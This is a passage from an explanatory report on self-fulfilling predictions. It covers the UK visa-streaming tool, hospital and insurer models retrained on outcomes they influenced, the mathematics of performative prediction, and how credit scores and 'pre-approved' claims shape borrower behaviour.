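The gap in success rates does not show how much the ratings influenced officials. Some red applications were presumably weaker, and officials would have refused many of them anyway.

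The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) challenged the tool in court in 2020, with the help of Foxglove, a legal nonprofit. According to its barristers' chambers (Monckton Chambers, *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, 2020), JCWI argued that the tool discriminated by race and that its "feedback loop" made it irrational. It also argued that the ratings promoted confirmation bias and so influenced decisions, although the tool was officially meant only to set the level of scrutiny. Foxglove cited a 2017 report in which the government's immigration inspector had called the tool a "de facto decision-making tool".

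The Home Office acknowledged that nationality was one of the factors, but how the tool weighed the factors never became public. In August 2020 it agreed to stop using the tool and to leave nationality out of the ratings while it redesigned the process. It denied that the tool was discriminatory. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls the case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. But the Home Office withdrew the tool before a hearing, so no court ruled on the discrimination claim or the alleged loop.

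Foxglove also reports that some universities and nonprofits had stopped trying to bring in colleagues from certain countries. Applications that are never filed can't be refused, so this would have made those nationalities look slightly better in the Home Office's count, even though fewer of their citizens came.

Computer Weekly (2020) reported that the redesign was due by October 30, 2020. More than two years later, the immigration inspectorate (ICIBI) found the Home Office using what it called an "interim workflow routing solution". The inspectorate concluded in *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023* that the replacement appeared to comply with equality law.

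### Retraining on outcomes the model influenced

Hospital researchers have measured the effects of repeatedly retraining models, mostly in simulations. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts a death and the doctors believe it, they may switch the patient to palliative care (which relieves symptoms without trying to cure), and the patient dies. The next model is then trained on that death as if the prediction had been correct.

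A simulation of this effect used the records of 31,269 intensive care patients, about 10% of whom had died. The first model wrongly predicted death for 20% of the survivors, or 180 of the 900 survivors in a group of 1,000 patients. If doctors follow every prediction and those 180 patients die as a result, the new data contain 280 deaths instead of 100. The first model's mistakes would then account for almost two-thirds of the deaths that the next model learns from.

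As retraining continued, the model wrongly predicted death for more and more survivors in a separate set of patients whose labels the simulation had not changed, but its AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients from low to high risk, barely changed. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but its threshold for predicting death was too low, a problem that a team monitoring only the AUC would have missed.

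Regular retraining worked better than leaving the original model alone when there was no feedback loop, but worse when there was one. The loop did its damage more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time.

The assumption that every wrongly flagged patient dies is extreme in medicine, but the equivalent assumption for approvals is much less so. When a reviewer follows a low score and refuses a request, the refusal itself immediately creates the label "denied".

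Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) added data on income and credit risk in a second set of simulations in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They found that complex models deteriorated faster than simple ones because they fit the false labels better. How often developers retrained made little difference if they kept all the old data, but frequent retraining did more harm if they discarded old records as new ones came in.

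Rejecting some of a model's mistakes helped more than expected. One model wrongly flagged 20% of negative cases, but its users accepted only a random half of those mistakes. Another wrongly flagged 10%, and its users accepted them all. Both produced about the same number of false labels at first, but the first model deteriorated less because its data also contained similar cases that users had labeled correctly. By the same reasoning, insurance reviewers who override even some wrong scores provide correct labels that can be used to train the next model.

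Cleaning the data afterwards was harder. Adam and colleagues tried three ways to identify the false labels, and none did better than chance on the credit data. They also point out that a silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing anyone its predictions, cannot reveal this problem.

Automatic approval produces a mix of labels from reviewers and the model itself. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) analyzes this arrangement, with a fixed number of human-labeled and model-labeled cases added in each round. In its experiments, retraining made classifiers more accurate but also more biased. The analysis assumes that the kinds of cases coming in stay the same, which is reasonable for its example of a program that labels photographs, but not for clinicians who change what they request.

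### When the model is right and the label changes

A useful warning can instead make a correct prediction look wrong in the data. If a hospital model correctly warns that a patient is likely to die and doctors prevent the death, the record shows a dangerously ill patient who survived. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period, changed some outcomes in the next as if doctors had used the model, and retrained it.

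One round of retraining reduced the model's AUC from 0.82 to 0.74, even when doctors prevented only 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. With each model set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors correctly cleared fell from 44% to 27%. In a group with 900 survivors, false alarms would rise from 504 to 657. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarizes the range of results in the published version of the study as a relative loss of 9% to 39% in this share after one retraining.

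The effect is large for such a small intervention, and another assumption may explain part of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff would neglect some patients the model called safe, causing 1% of those it had correctly cleared to die. In a group of 1,000 patients with 100 expected deaths, the simulation would prevent four or five deaths and add about four. The added deaths would be among patients who looked healthy, so a model required to catch 90% of all deaths would have to raise many more false alarms. When the researchers increased the share of prevented deaths tenfold, to 50%, the share of survivors the model cleared, averaged over all rounds, fell only from 48% to 41%.

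Using one model can also damage the training data for another. In a further simulation, doctors used a model that predicts kidney injury, and the researchers then trained a new model to predict deaths. Preventing a kidney injury sometimes prevents a death, so using the first model altered the records from which the new model learned. The published version reports that the new model lost 8% to 15% of its ability to correctly identify survivors.

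A model can also appear to get worse when it hasn't changed. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated clinicians who treated more of the patients a model flagged. The more often they prevented the bad outcome, the lower the model's measured accuracy, although its predictions were the same. A hospital that relied on those figures alone might retrain or abandon a model that was working.

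An insurer could have both problems at once. When reviewers follow a mistaken low score, the records make it look correct, but when a clinic responds to a low score by adding a missing note, the records make a reasonable prediction look wrong. These effects can partly cancel in the overall accuracy figure.

### Evidence from deployed models

More recent work suggests that a single round of retraining may do less harm than the early simulations implied. Since October 2020, the CHARTwatch system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has warned staff about patients on medical wards who may deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reviewing patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34.

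The researchers used what they learned from those alerts to simulate retraining. In the scenario closest to the hospital's experience, the system prevented about 10% of the outcomes it predicted. Each round of retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over successive rounds. Removing patients who had an alert and then did not deteriorate reduced these losses. The results come from simulations reported in a conference poster about one hospital.

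In Scotland, a tool called SPARRA predicts emergency hospital admissions. Family doctors could already see the third version's scores while developers were building the fourth. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises the possibility that doctors' responses to those scores had altered the data. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis from outside medicine, which found that home price estimates on the real estate website Zillow amplified errors, especially by inflating prices after an estimate that was too high.

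No published study appears to have followed a deployed approval model through a full cycle, from its scores to reviewers' decisions, the resulting labels, the retrained model and the next round of decisions. Mello and colleagues warn that insurers' models will entrench past denials. This is a reasonable inference from how developers train the models, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

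Such a study would be difficult even with an insurer's full cooperation. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) explains that once developers update a model with past patients' outcomes, those outcomes affect later patients' treatment. Researchers then can't analyze the patients as independent cases, which standard methods require. To study approvals, they would also need an independent judgment of each request's merit, because a new model that agreed perfectly with the latest decisions might only have learned to repeat the old model's decisions.

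## What repeated retraining converges to

If an insurer keeps retraining its approval model on decisions the model has influenced, the scores may settle, swing back and forth, or keep moving in one direction. Which happens depends on how strongly reviewers and clinicians respond to a score. The worked examples assume the strength of that response rather than taking it from data.

### Can a published forecast come true?

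In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would react to a published forecast and so change the result. Two replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani considered prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon considered election forecasts. Both papers concluded that a forecast can influence the result and still come true.

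Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the argument in its simplest form. Let R(p) be the approval rate that results when an insurer publishes the forecast p. The approval rate can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. So if R has no sudden jumps, some forecast p from 0 to 1 must satisfy R(p) = p.

This holds even for self-negating forecasts. Suppose clinics prepare their files more carefully when they expect a refusal, so that a forecast of p leads to an approval rate of R(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 0.8 leads to a rate of 0.5, and a forecast of 0.4 to a rate of 0.7. Both forecasts are wrong, but a forecast of 0.6 leads to a rate of 0.6.

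The argument proves that a correct forecast exists without showing how to find it, and it doesn't cover every setting. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a more general model of markets under uncertainty and found that a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Retraining as a repeated update

A 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, also called *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They replaced the single forecast with a model that scores many different cases. Their main tool is a map from models to data. For each model an insurer might deploy, the map gives the requests and decisions that would follow. The insurer doesn't know this map and can only deploy a model and see what comes in.

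Developers measure a model's errors with a loss, such as the squared difference between the score and the result (1 for approved, 0 for denied). Let L(m, n) be the average loss of model m on the data that arrive while model n is in use.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The next model is the m that minimizes L(m, current model) | Fit the latest data as closely as possible |
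| Model p is performatively stable | L(p, p) ≤ L(m, p) for every m | No other model fits p's data better than p does |
| Model q is performatively optimal | L(q, q) ≤ L(m, m) for every m | No other model would have a lower loss on the data it would itself produce |

The stable model can differ from the optimal one if anyone acts on the scores. If everyone ignored the scores, the data would be the same whichever model was in use, and the stable model would also be optimal.

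An insurer can check stability with data it already has, by fitting a new model to the latest records and seeing whether it beats the current one. To check optimality, it would have to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that developers collect give them no reason to change the model.

### How weak the influence has to be

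Perdomo and colleagues found a condition under which retraining is certain to reach a stable model. It combines three quantities:

ρ = sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature.

Sensitivity is how much the data change when the model changes by a given amount. Smoothness is how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and so shift the best fit. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit, and a sharper rise makes that shift smaller.

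If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. Ten rounds therefore remove at least 99.9% of the original distance when ρ = 0.5, but only at least about 65% when ρ = 0.9.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any part of the condition is missing. In one of their examples, the model is a single number between −1 and 1, and the loss is that number multiplied by the outcome, so the loss has no curvature. The best model is −1 when the outcome is positive and 1 when it is negative. If the outcome always has the same sign as the current model, retraining flips the model between 1 and −1 forever, however small the outcome is. A model of 0 is stable, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point.

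Smoothness and curvature cancel out for a model that gives each type of request its own score and minimizes squared error. If the approval rate is also a linear function of the score, ρ equals the absolute value of the feedback strength β, which is the change in the approval rate per unit change in the score.

### A straight-line response

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) works out this case in full. Suppose that when a type of request has score h, reviewers approve a share s + βh of those requests. Hardt calls s the stable signal. It does not depend on the model, and in this setting it is the approval rate that would result from a score of zero.

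A model that minimizes squared error predicts the average result for each type, so the next score is

h′ = s + βh.

A stable score h\* has to satisfy h\* = s + βh\*, which gives

h\* = s / (1 − β), provided β is not 1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h′ − h\* = β(h − h\*), so each round multiplies the difference from the stable score by β. The score approaches the stable score from one side if β is between 0 and 1, and overshoots it by a smaller amount each time if β is between −1 and 0. The careful clinics have s = 0.9 and β = −0.5, so a score that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.575 on its way to 0.6. The 1954 argument proved only that such a forecast exists, but in this case ordinary retraining converges to it.

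Changes in the number of requests of each type don't affect the result, as long as some of every type keep arriving. The exception is when clinicians hold back mainly strong or mainly weak requests, because this changes s or β.

### Slow correction, or none

In the invented example, independent clinicians would approve 70% of both types of injection request, but the first model scores type A at 0.80 and type B at 0.50. Suppose new reviewers judge merit correctly but give it little weight, so that

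approval rate = 0.2 × merit + 0.8 × score.

With merit at 0.70, s is 0.14 for both types and β is 0.8. The stable score is 0.14 / 0.2 = 0.70, which equals the merit.

| Rounds of retraining | Type A score | Type B score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| No limit | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Retraining gradually removes the bias that the first model learned from the old reviewers. But it takes 14 rounds to bring the type B score within one point of 0.70, or 14 years if the insurer retrains once a year. With 500 requests of each type a year, reviewers would approve about 400 fewer type B requests and about 200 more type A requests than merit would justify over the whole correction.

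If the reviewers copy the score instead, β is 1 and s is 0, so h′ = h. A score of 0.50 produces an approval rate of 50%, and a score of 0.10 would produce 10%. Retraining therefore leaves any score unchanged, and any score appears accurate when checked against the insurer's own decisions.

A real insurer's scores would still drift in this case. If reviewers approved each of 500 requests with a probability equal to the score, chance alone would typically move the yearly approval rate by about two percentage points, and retraining would not correct the change. If reviewers copied the score but also approved one extra request per hundred, the formula would have no stable score, and the score would rise by one percentage point each round until it reached 100%.

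An insurer's β probably depends on how managers use the score. Former naviHealth employees described staff targets that kept total stays within 1% of the forecast. Those targets would push β for the length of stay toward 1. If reviewers are free to ignore the score, β could be near zero.

### A cutoff that keeps two types apart

Reviewers may respond to a cutoff instead of to small differences in the score. Suppose they read requests that score 0.6 or more quickly and approve 80% of them, but examine the rest closely and approve 50%. If type A has a score of 0.80, reviewers approve 80% of its requests, and its score is still 0.80 after retraining. If type B has a score of 0.50, they approve 50%, and its score also stays the same.

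The two types stay 30 points apart forever, although their merit is equal. Retraining more often or collecting more records would not help, because both scores already match the records exactly.

Each type's final score depends entirely on which side of the cutoff it starts. If the first model had scored type B at 0.60, the next score would have been 0.80, but a first score of 0.59 would have led to 0.50. A one-point difference in the first model, which could easily be due to chance, would become a permanent difference of 30 points.

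### How a small gap grows

Even without a cutoff, feedback can widen a gap between two types. Suppose β is 0.6 and the stable signals are 0.2 and 0.3, which means that reviewers would approve the second type ten points more often if both had the same score. The stable scores are

0.2 / 0.4 = 0.50 and 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

The gap of 0.10 has become 0.25 because feedback multiplies any difference in the signals by 1 / (1 − β). The multiplier is 2.5 at β = 0.6, 5 at 0.8, and 10 at 0.9. It is the same whether the original gap reflects a real difference in merit or a prejudice. In the slow-correction example, β was higher, but the gap closed because reviewers treated the two types identically apart from their scores.

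Feedback can also reverse the order of two types if reviewers follow the score more closely for one of them. A type with a signal of 0.30 and a β of 0.50 settles at 0.60, while a type with a signal of 0.25 and a β of 0.65 settles at 0.71. Hardt's formulas allow β to differ between types. The stable score is still easy to calculate, but a higher score no longer implies a stronger signal.

### When feedback is strong

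A β above 1 means the result moves further than the prediction. An approval rate cannot respond this strongly along a straight line over the whole range of scores, because it must stay between 0 and 100%. But Hardt shows that the same update can apply to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of approvals to denials, when developers train the model with the most common loss for yes-or-no labels. β can be any size on that scale.

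Suppose s is 0 and β is 2 on the log-odds scale, so that each round doubles the log-odds of approval. A type that starts with a 55% chance of approval rises to 60%, 69%, 83% and 96% over four rounds, while a type that starts at 45% falls to 40%, 31%, 17% and 4%. The gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 92.

Hardt's main result is that retraining can still recover the stable signal when feedback is strong, if developers add a penalty for large predictions. This is called regularization, and developers normally use it to stop a model from fitting accidents in its data. With a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, the update becomes

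h′ = (s + βh) / (1 + δ),

and the stable prediction becomes s / (1 + δ − β). For positive feedback, retraining converges whenever δ is greater than β − 1.

Hardt's own example is a video service that predicts how long people will watch. Suppose two videos would get 2 and 3 minutes of viewing on quality alone, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes because the service displays the video more prominently. If the prediction for the first video starts at zero, retraining without a penalty raises it to 2, 5 and then 9.5 minutes, and it keeps growing. With a penalty of δ = 1, the predictions settle at 4 and 6 minutes. Both are double the viewing time that quality alone would earn, so the service still ranks the better video first.

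That may be enough for a service that only has to rank videos. Developers can get the same ranking by rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proved that this works for positive feedback of any strength, unless the first predictions point in exactly the opposite direction to the signal. Even if display accounts for 90% of a click and quality for 10%, the ranking eventually follows quality. It takes a while, though, because each round is then only guaranteed to reduce Hardt's measure of the error by 10%.

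An approval model has to score requests at the right level as well as rank them correctly. In the slow-correction example, a penalty of δ = 1 would make the scores settle at 0.14 / 1.2, or about 0.12, instead of 0.70. Reviewers who gave the score the same weight as before would then approve only 23% of requests. Hardt gives a formula for converting penalized predictions back, which here means multiplying them by six, but the reviewers would already have acted on the low scores. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, by Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), also warns that extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful stable models.

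### Estimating β from two rounds

In Hardt's linear case, developers can calculate β from three successive models without waiting for the scores to settle. Each change in the score is β times the previous change, so

β = (third score − second score) / (second score − first score).

If they use a penalty, they multiply the result by 1 + δ.

In the slow-correction example, the first three type B scores are 0.500, 0.540 and 0.572. The changes are 0.040 and 0.032, so β = 0.032 / 0.040 = 0.8. The stable signal is 0.540 − 0.8 × 0.500 = 0.14, and the stable score is 0.14 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.70. The developers could switch to that score immediately instead of waiting years for retraining to reach it.

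The calculation is exact only if nothing else changes between rounds. If the insurer relaxes its coverage policy slightly after the first round, raising s from 0.14 to 0.15, the third score is 0.582 instead of 0.572. The formula then gives β = 1.05 and a stable score of −0.30, which is impossible for a probability. Hardt notes that the ratio no longer isolates β when the signal or the feedback varies over time.

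Small samples also make the two changes in this example hard to tell apart. They differ by less than one point, and with 500 requests a year, chance moves the approval rate by about two points. An insurer with hundreds of thousands of requests could measure the changes much more precisely, but would still have to rule out changes in policy, staff and patients as causes.

### Strictness can be a stable signal

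The mathematics requires only that the stable signal not depend on the model. Hardt describes this signal as something like an item's intrinsic quality, but an insurer's strictness also meets the requirement.

Suppose the reviewers in the slow-correction example want to approve 45% of requests, although independent clinicians would approve 70%. They still weight their own view at 0.2 and the score at 0.8. The signal is now 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, and the scores for both types settle at 0.45. Retraining has removed the first model's bias against type B, but type B's score has fallen from 0.50 to 0.45, and reviewers refuse many appropriate requests of both types.

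The insurer could not distinguish this from a true merit of 45% using its records, because in both cases the scores would follow the same path and the estimate of β would be 0.8.

If the insurer becomes stricter or more lenient over the years, the scores change with it. Hardt shows that the first model's influence still fades as long as β stays safely below 1, even if the signal never settles. Retraining can therefore remove an old mistake from the model and still reproduce the institution's current practices.

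### Why a stable model need not be the best one

A stable model fits the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. For approvals, suppose reviewers approve 60% of one type and 40% of another when both score 0.5, and β is 0.3.

| Model | Scores | Actual approval rates | Average squared error |
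|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.64 and 0.36 | 64% and 36% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.75 and 0.25 | 67.5% and 32.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model's scores come true exactly, while the optimal model's are off by 7.5 points. The optimal model still has a lower average error, because its exaggerated scores push the reviewers' decisions closer to all or nothing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A performatively optimal model is optimal only for the loss its developers chose, and here steering makes the predictions slightly more accurate but leaves patients whose requests are of the second type worse off.

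*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Hypothetical reviewers copy the score, but add one percentage point if it is 0.5 or lower and subtract one if it is higher. Retraining moves every score toward 0.5 and then keeps it within about a point of that value. Choosing at random between two scores very close to 0.5 gives predictions that match the average result almost perfectly but don't help anyone guess which requests will succeed. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst any model could have in this setting.

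A model that predicted 0 for every request would have an error of only 0.01, because the reviewers would refuse 99% of requests. A model that predicted 1 for every request would have the same error, because the reviewers would then approve 99%, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either model.

The difference between stable and optimal models matters less when predictions have little influence. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for losses with enough curvature and data that are not very sensitive to the model, every stable model lies close to every optimal one. Neither stability nor optimality makes a model fair, as the stable but unequal scores in the cutoff example show.

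### When no single model is stable

A cutoff can also leave an insurer with no stable score. Suppose clinics whose requests score 0.5 or more get complacent and send careless files, which reviewers always refuse. When the score is lower, clinics send perfect files, which reviewers always approve. If the insurer retrains on the latest data, a score of 0 leads to 100% approval, so the next score is 1. That score leads to no approvals, so the next score is 0, and the cycle repeats forever. This adapts an example from Perdomo and colleagues to approvals. The 1954 argument doesn't apply here because the approval rate jumps at the cutoff.

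Such jumps are common wherever people act on a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff.

A stable model may be very hard to find, even if one exists and the response has no jumps. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own. They consider a fast general method unlikely. The problem remains hard even with squared error and data that shift linearly with the model.

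This result is compatible with Hardt's simple formula for the straight-line case, because Hardt lets predictions take any value, while Anagnostides and colleagues confine many interacting parameters to fixed limits, such as 0 to 1. Their result also concerns the worst case, so a particular insurer's problem could be much easier.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by using several models and choosing among them at random. They start from no-regret algorithms, a family of methods for updating a model as data arrive. Over time, the average loss of such a method gets as close as desired to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. This holds for any data, including data that the models themselves influenced.

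Farina and Perdomo proved that a random choice among all the models used during retraining is approximately stable, meaning that on average no single model would have fitted the resulting data much better. This holds regardless of how people respond, and the approximation improves with the number of rounds.

For the complacent clinics, retraining on all past records instead of only the latest is enough to make the scores converge. Starting from 0, the scores go to 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and keep approaching 0.5. This is a stable mixture, and in this example it is also close to optimal. Yet no single round has a 50% approval rate, because reviewers refuse everything when the score is exactly 0.5 and approve everything when it is slightly lower.

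Mixtures can take many rounds to find, and an insurer may deploy a new model only a few times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduced the number of deployments needed to roughly d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters in the model and ε is the permitted error. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. For a model with ten parameters and an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 46 deployments. The earlier guarantee for the same class of losses grows with 1/ε², which is 10,000 in this example. Both figures leave out constant factors, so they indicate only the scale of the improvement.

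Farina and Perdomo showed that if ρ is 1 or less, developers can average the parameters of the models in such a mixture to get a single stable model. Developers need to randomize only when feedback is stronger than that or the response has jumps. Two identical requests could then get different scores because the insurer happened to use different models for them.

The basic theory assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whichever models came before it. This assumption is doubtful in medicine, where hospital admissions stayed low for years after Medicare's auditors had eased off. Farina and Perdomo extended their guarantee to data that depend on the whole history of models, and to several organizations that retrain at once, as an insurer and the vendors of denial predictors might. In each case, they guarantee that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss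 on the data that actually arrived.

An insurer can meet that standard and still treat equal requests differently. In the cutoff example, a no-regret algorithm that starts with scores of 0.80 for type A and 0.50 for type B need not change either score.

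## How credit scores change borrowers and hide the refused

A low credit score can help cause the default it predicts. It may bring a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, or cut the borrower off from cheaper lenders. The lender's decision alone doesn't make the prediction come true, whereas an insurer's reviewers can fulfill an approval score's prediction simply by following it. Some people who expect a refusal never apply for a loan, and the lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

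### Does a higher rate cause default?

Borrowers who pay high rates default more often, but the rate may not be the cause. The lender may have charged them more because it correctly judged them risky. A high advertised rate may also put off people with better options, so mostly riskier borrowers accept it.

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated these explanations with an experiment at a South African company that made small loans, mostly for four months, at about 200% annual interest. In 2003 the company mailed offers to about 58,000 former clients with good repayment records. Each letter offered a monthly interest rate chosen at random between 3.25% and the client's normal rate, which was at most 11.75%. Of the 5,028 people who applied, 4,348 got a loan.

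After a loan officer approved a loan, software revealed the actual rate, which for 41% of clients was lower than the rate in the letter. Some people who had accepted a high rate therefore paid a low one. They had responded to the same offer as those who paid the high rate, so any difference in repayment had to come from the rate itself. The company also promised a randomly chosen 47% of clients that they would keep their new rate on further loans for a year if they stayed in good standing.

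| Measure of default | Average | Change if the monthly rate is one point lower | Change if the company promises cheaper future loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of debt past due | 9% | −0.5 points | −1.9 points |
| Share of months in arrears | 22% | −0.6 points | −2.8 points |
| Loans in collection | 12% | −0.1 points | −2.5 points |

The effects of the current rate are small, and only the effect on months in arrears is marginally distinguishable from chance. But the experiment doesn't rule out a meaningful effect. If the estimate in the first row is right, the average discount of 3.5 points would reduce the share of debt past due by about a fifth. The rate in the letter had no clear effect either, so people who accepted high-rate offers were not noticeably worse risks.

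The promise of cheaper loans reduced default by 13% to 21%. This suggests another way a low score could cause the default it predicts. A borrower who expects bad terms next time, however well they repay, has less to lose by defaulting.

All of these clients had repaid the company before. First-time borrowers defaulted twice as often, and the company refused half of its new applicants, so a high rate could burden first-time borrowers quite differently.

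### When a score falls for no good reason

A more direct test is to change the score without changing the borrower. When someone applies for credit, the lender's check of their credit record, called an inquiry, can lower their score. Scoring formulas may count several inquiries within 14 days as one, so a person who shops for a loan for slightly longer than that gets an extra counted inquiry. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) compared people on either side of this cutoff and found that an extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average.

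People with clean records defaulted no more often afterwards, but among those whose records already showed serious problems, the default rate rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default in this second group is self-fulfilling. Their estimate covers all effects of a lower score, including higher interest rates and refusals.

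They also show that a scoring company benefits from the defaults its scores cause if it measures success by how well it ranks borrowers, but has a reason to prevent them if it measures success by forecast accuracy. Suppose 10 of 100 safe borrowers and 20 of 100 risky borrowers would default, and low scores push three more of the risky ones into default. The AUC, which measures ranking, rises from about 0.60 to 0.62 because a larger share of defaulters now have low scores. But forecasts for the risky group get worse. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast has an average squared error of 0.16 when the chance of default is 20%, and 0.18 when it is 23%.

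Borrowing from an expensive lender can also damage a person's standing with other lenders. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2020), in *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness*, studied applicants to a high-cost UK lender. The lender assigned applications to loan officers at random, and some officers were more lenient than others. According to an early draft, *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (2016), being assigned an officer one standard deviation more lenient raised the share of applicants who took a loan by 2.2%, from a baseline of 67%. The comparison therefore depends on the small share of applicants for whom the choice of officer determined whether they took a loan.

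For these applicants, taking the loan lowered their credit scores and reduced the credit they later got from banks, but did not affect how well they repaid later debts. Scores and bank credit did not fall in this way for applicants whom lenders already considered high-risk, probably because another expensive loan gave banks little new information.

The 2016 and 2017 drafts reported that the loans led to more default, which would mean that the lower scores came true. But in the published version, the scores fell although the borrowers had not become worse risks. A bank that refuses such a borrower cannot discover that the risk had not risen.

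In that case, the borrower's reputation confirms itself. Someone who loses access to bank credit may have to go back to the high-cost lender, and the new loan becomes further evidence against them. *Reborrowing is norm for high cost credit customers* describes interviews that the UK's financial regulator commissioned. The most common reason people gave for borrowing again from a high-cost lender was that they had no other option. Some also said they knew the lender would accept them.

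The effect may not be general. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2018), in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers*, note that American studies found no effect on credit scores from payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due within weeks. This could be because many payday borrowers already have poor scores, like the British applicants whose scores did not fall.

### Applying when refusal is likely

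Economists use the term "discouraged borrowers" for people who want a loan but don't apply because they expect to be refused. They are hard to count because they don't show up in application records. Researchers can more easily study people who do apply but stop looking for a better deal because they fear being turned down.

*Searching for Approval* (Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues, 2024) models how American borrowers search for mortgages. Suppose finding another offer takes a borrower an amount c of time and effort, and lenders approve the borrower's applications with probability p. A better offer helps only if the lender approves the loan, so the borrower searches like someone who is certain of approval but needs c/p of time and effort to find each offer.

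Agarwal and colleagues estimate that an additional search costs the average borrower as much as 0.30 percentage points of interest, or about $30 a month on a typical loan. A borrower sure of approval will keep searching while the expected saving is greater than that, but one with a 50% chance needs an expected saving of 0.60 points if approved, and so will accept a more expensive loan.

Data linking mortgages to credit reports support the model. Borrowers who applied to more lenders paid higher rates on average and were more likely to default, even after the researchers accounted for the characteristics that lenders use to set rates. Ordinary search theory predicts that people who shop around pay less, which was true only of borrowers with almost no risk of refusal (rejection rates below 1.25%).

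Expensive loans can default more often even if the high rate does no harm, because riskier borrowers accept high rates when they expect other lenders to turn them down. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the rate has no effect on default, so in their model the whole difference in defaults comes from who takes which loan. Karlan and Zinman found only weak evidence of this sorting, but their borrowers were deciding whether to accept one company's offer, not searching among lenders.

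When some lenders reject a group more often, even lenders that treat everyone alike can end up charging that group more. If half the lenders in a region rejected one group of borrowers twice as often as normal, the model predicts that the group would pay 0.29 points more on average. The other lenders would raise their rates too, because they would know that these borrowers had fewer alternatives. Agarwal and colleagues warned in a 2020 draft that better screening with AI could make the sorting worse by widening the gap between safer and riskier borrowers in their chances of approval, and so in the rates they are willing to accept.

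None of this measures how many people give up, because the model assumes everyone keeps searching until they get a loan. The survey evidence that Agarwal and colleagues cite concerns the opposite reaction. Of the mortgage borrowers who applied to several lenders, 28% said they did so because they were worried about qualifying.

### "Pre-approved"

Many people now see a prediction of the lender's decision before they apply for credit. Credit Karma, an American company that offers free credit monitoring, shows its members ads for credit cards and loans. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2023) that the company had told members they were "pre-approved" or had "90% odds" of approval without good grounds. The "pre-approved" claims ran from February 2018 to April 2021.

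The card companies had not approved these people, and for many of the offers they refused almost a third of the members who applied. Credit Karma knew from testing different wordings that members were more likely to click on "preapproved" than on a message that they had "excellent" odds, according to Finextra's *FTC fines Credit Karma 3m over false pre approved offers*. The company agreed to pay $3 million and to stop making approval claims without a reasonable basis, but neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

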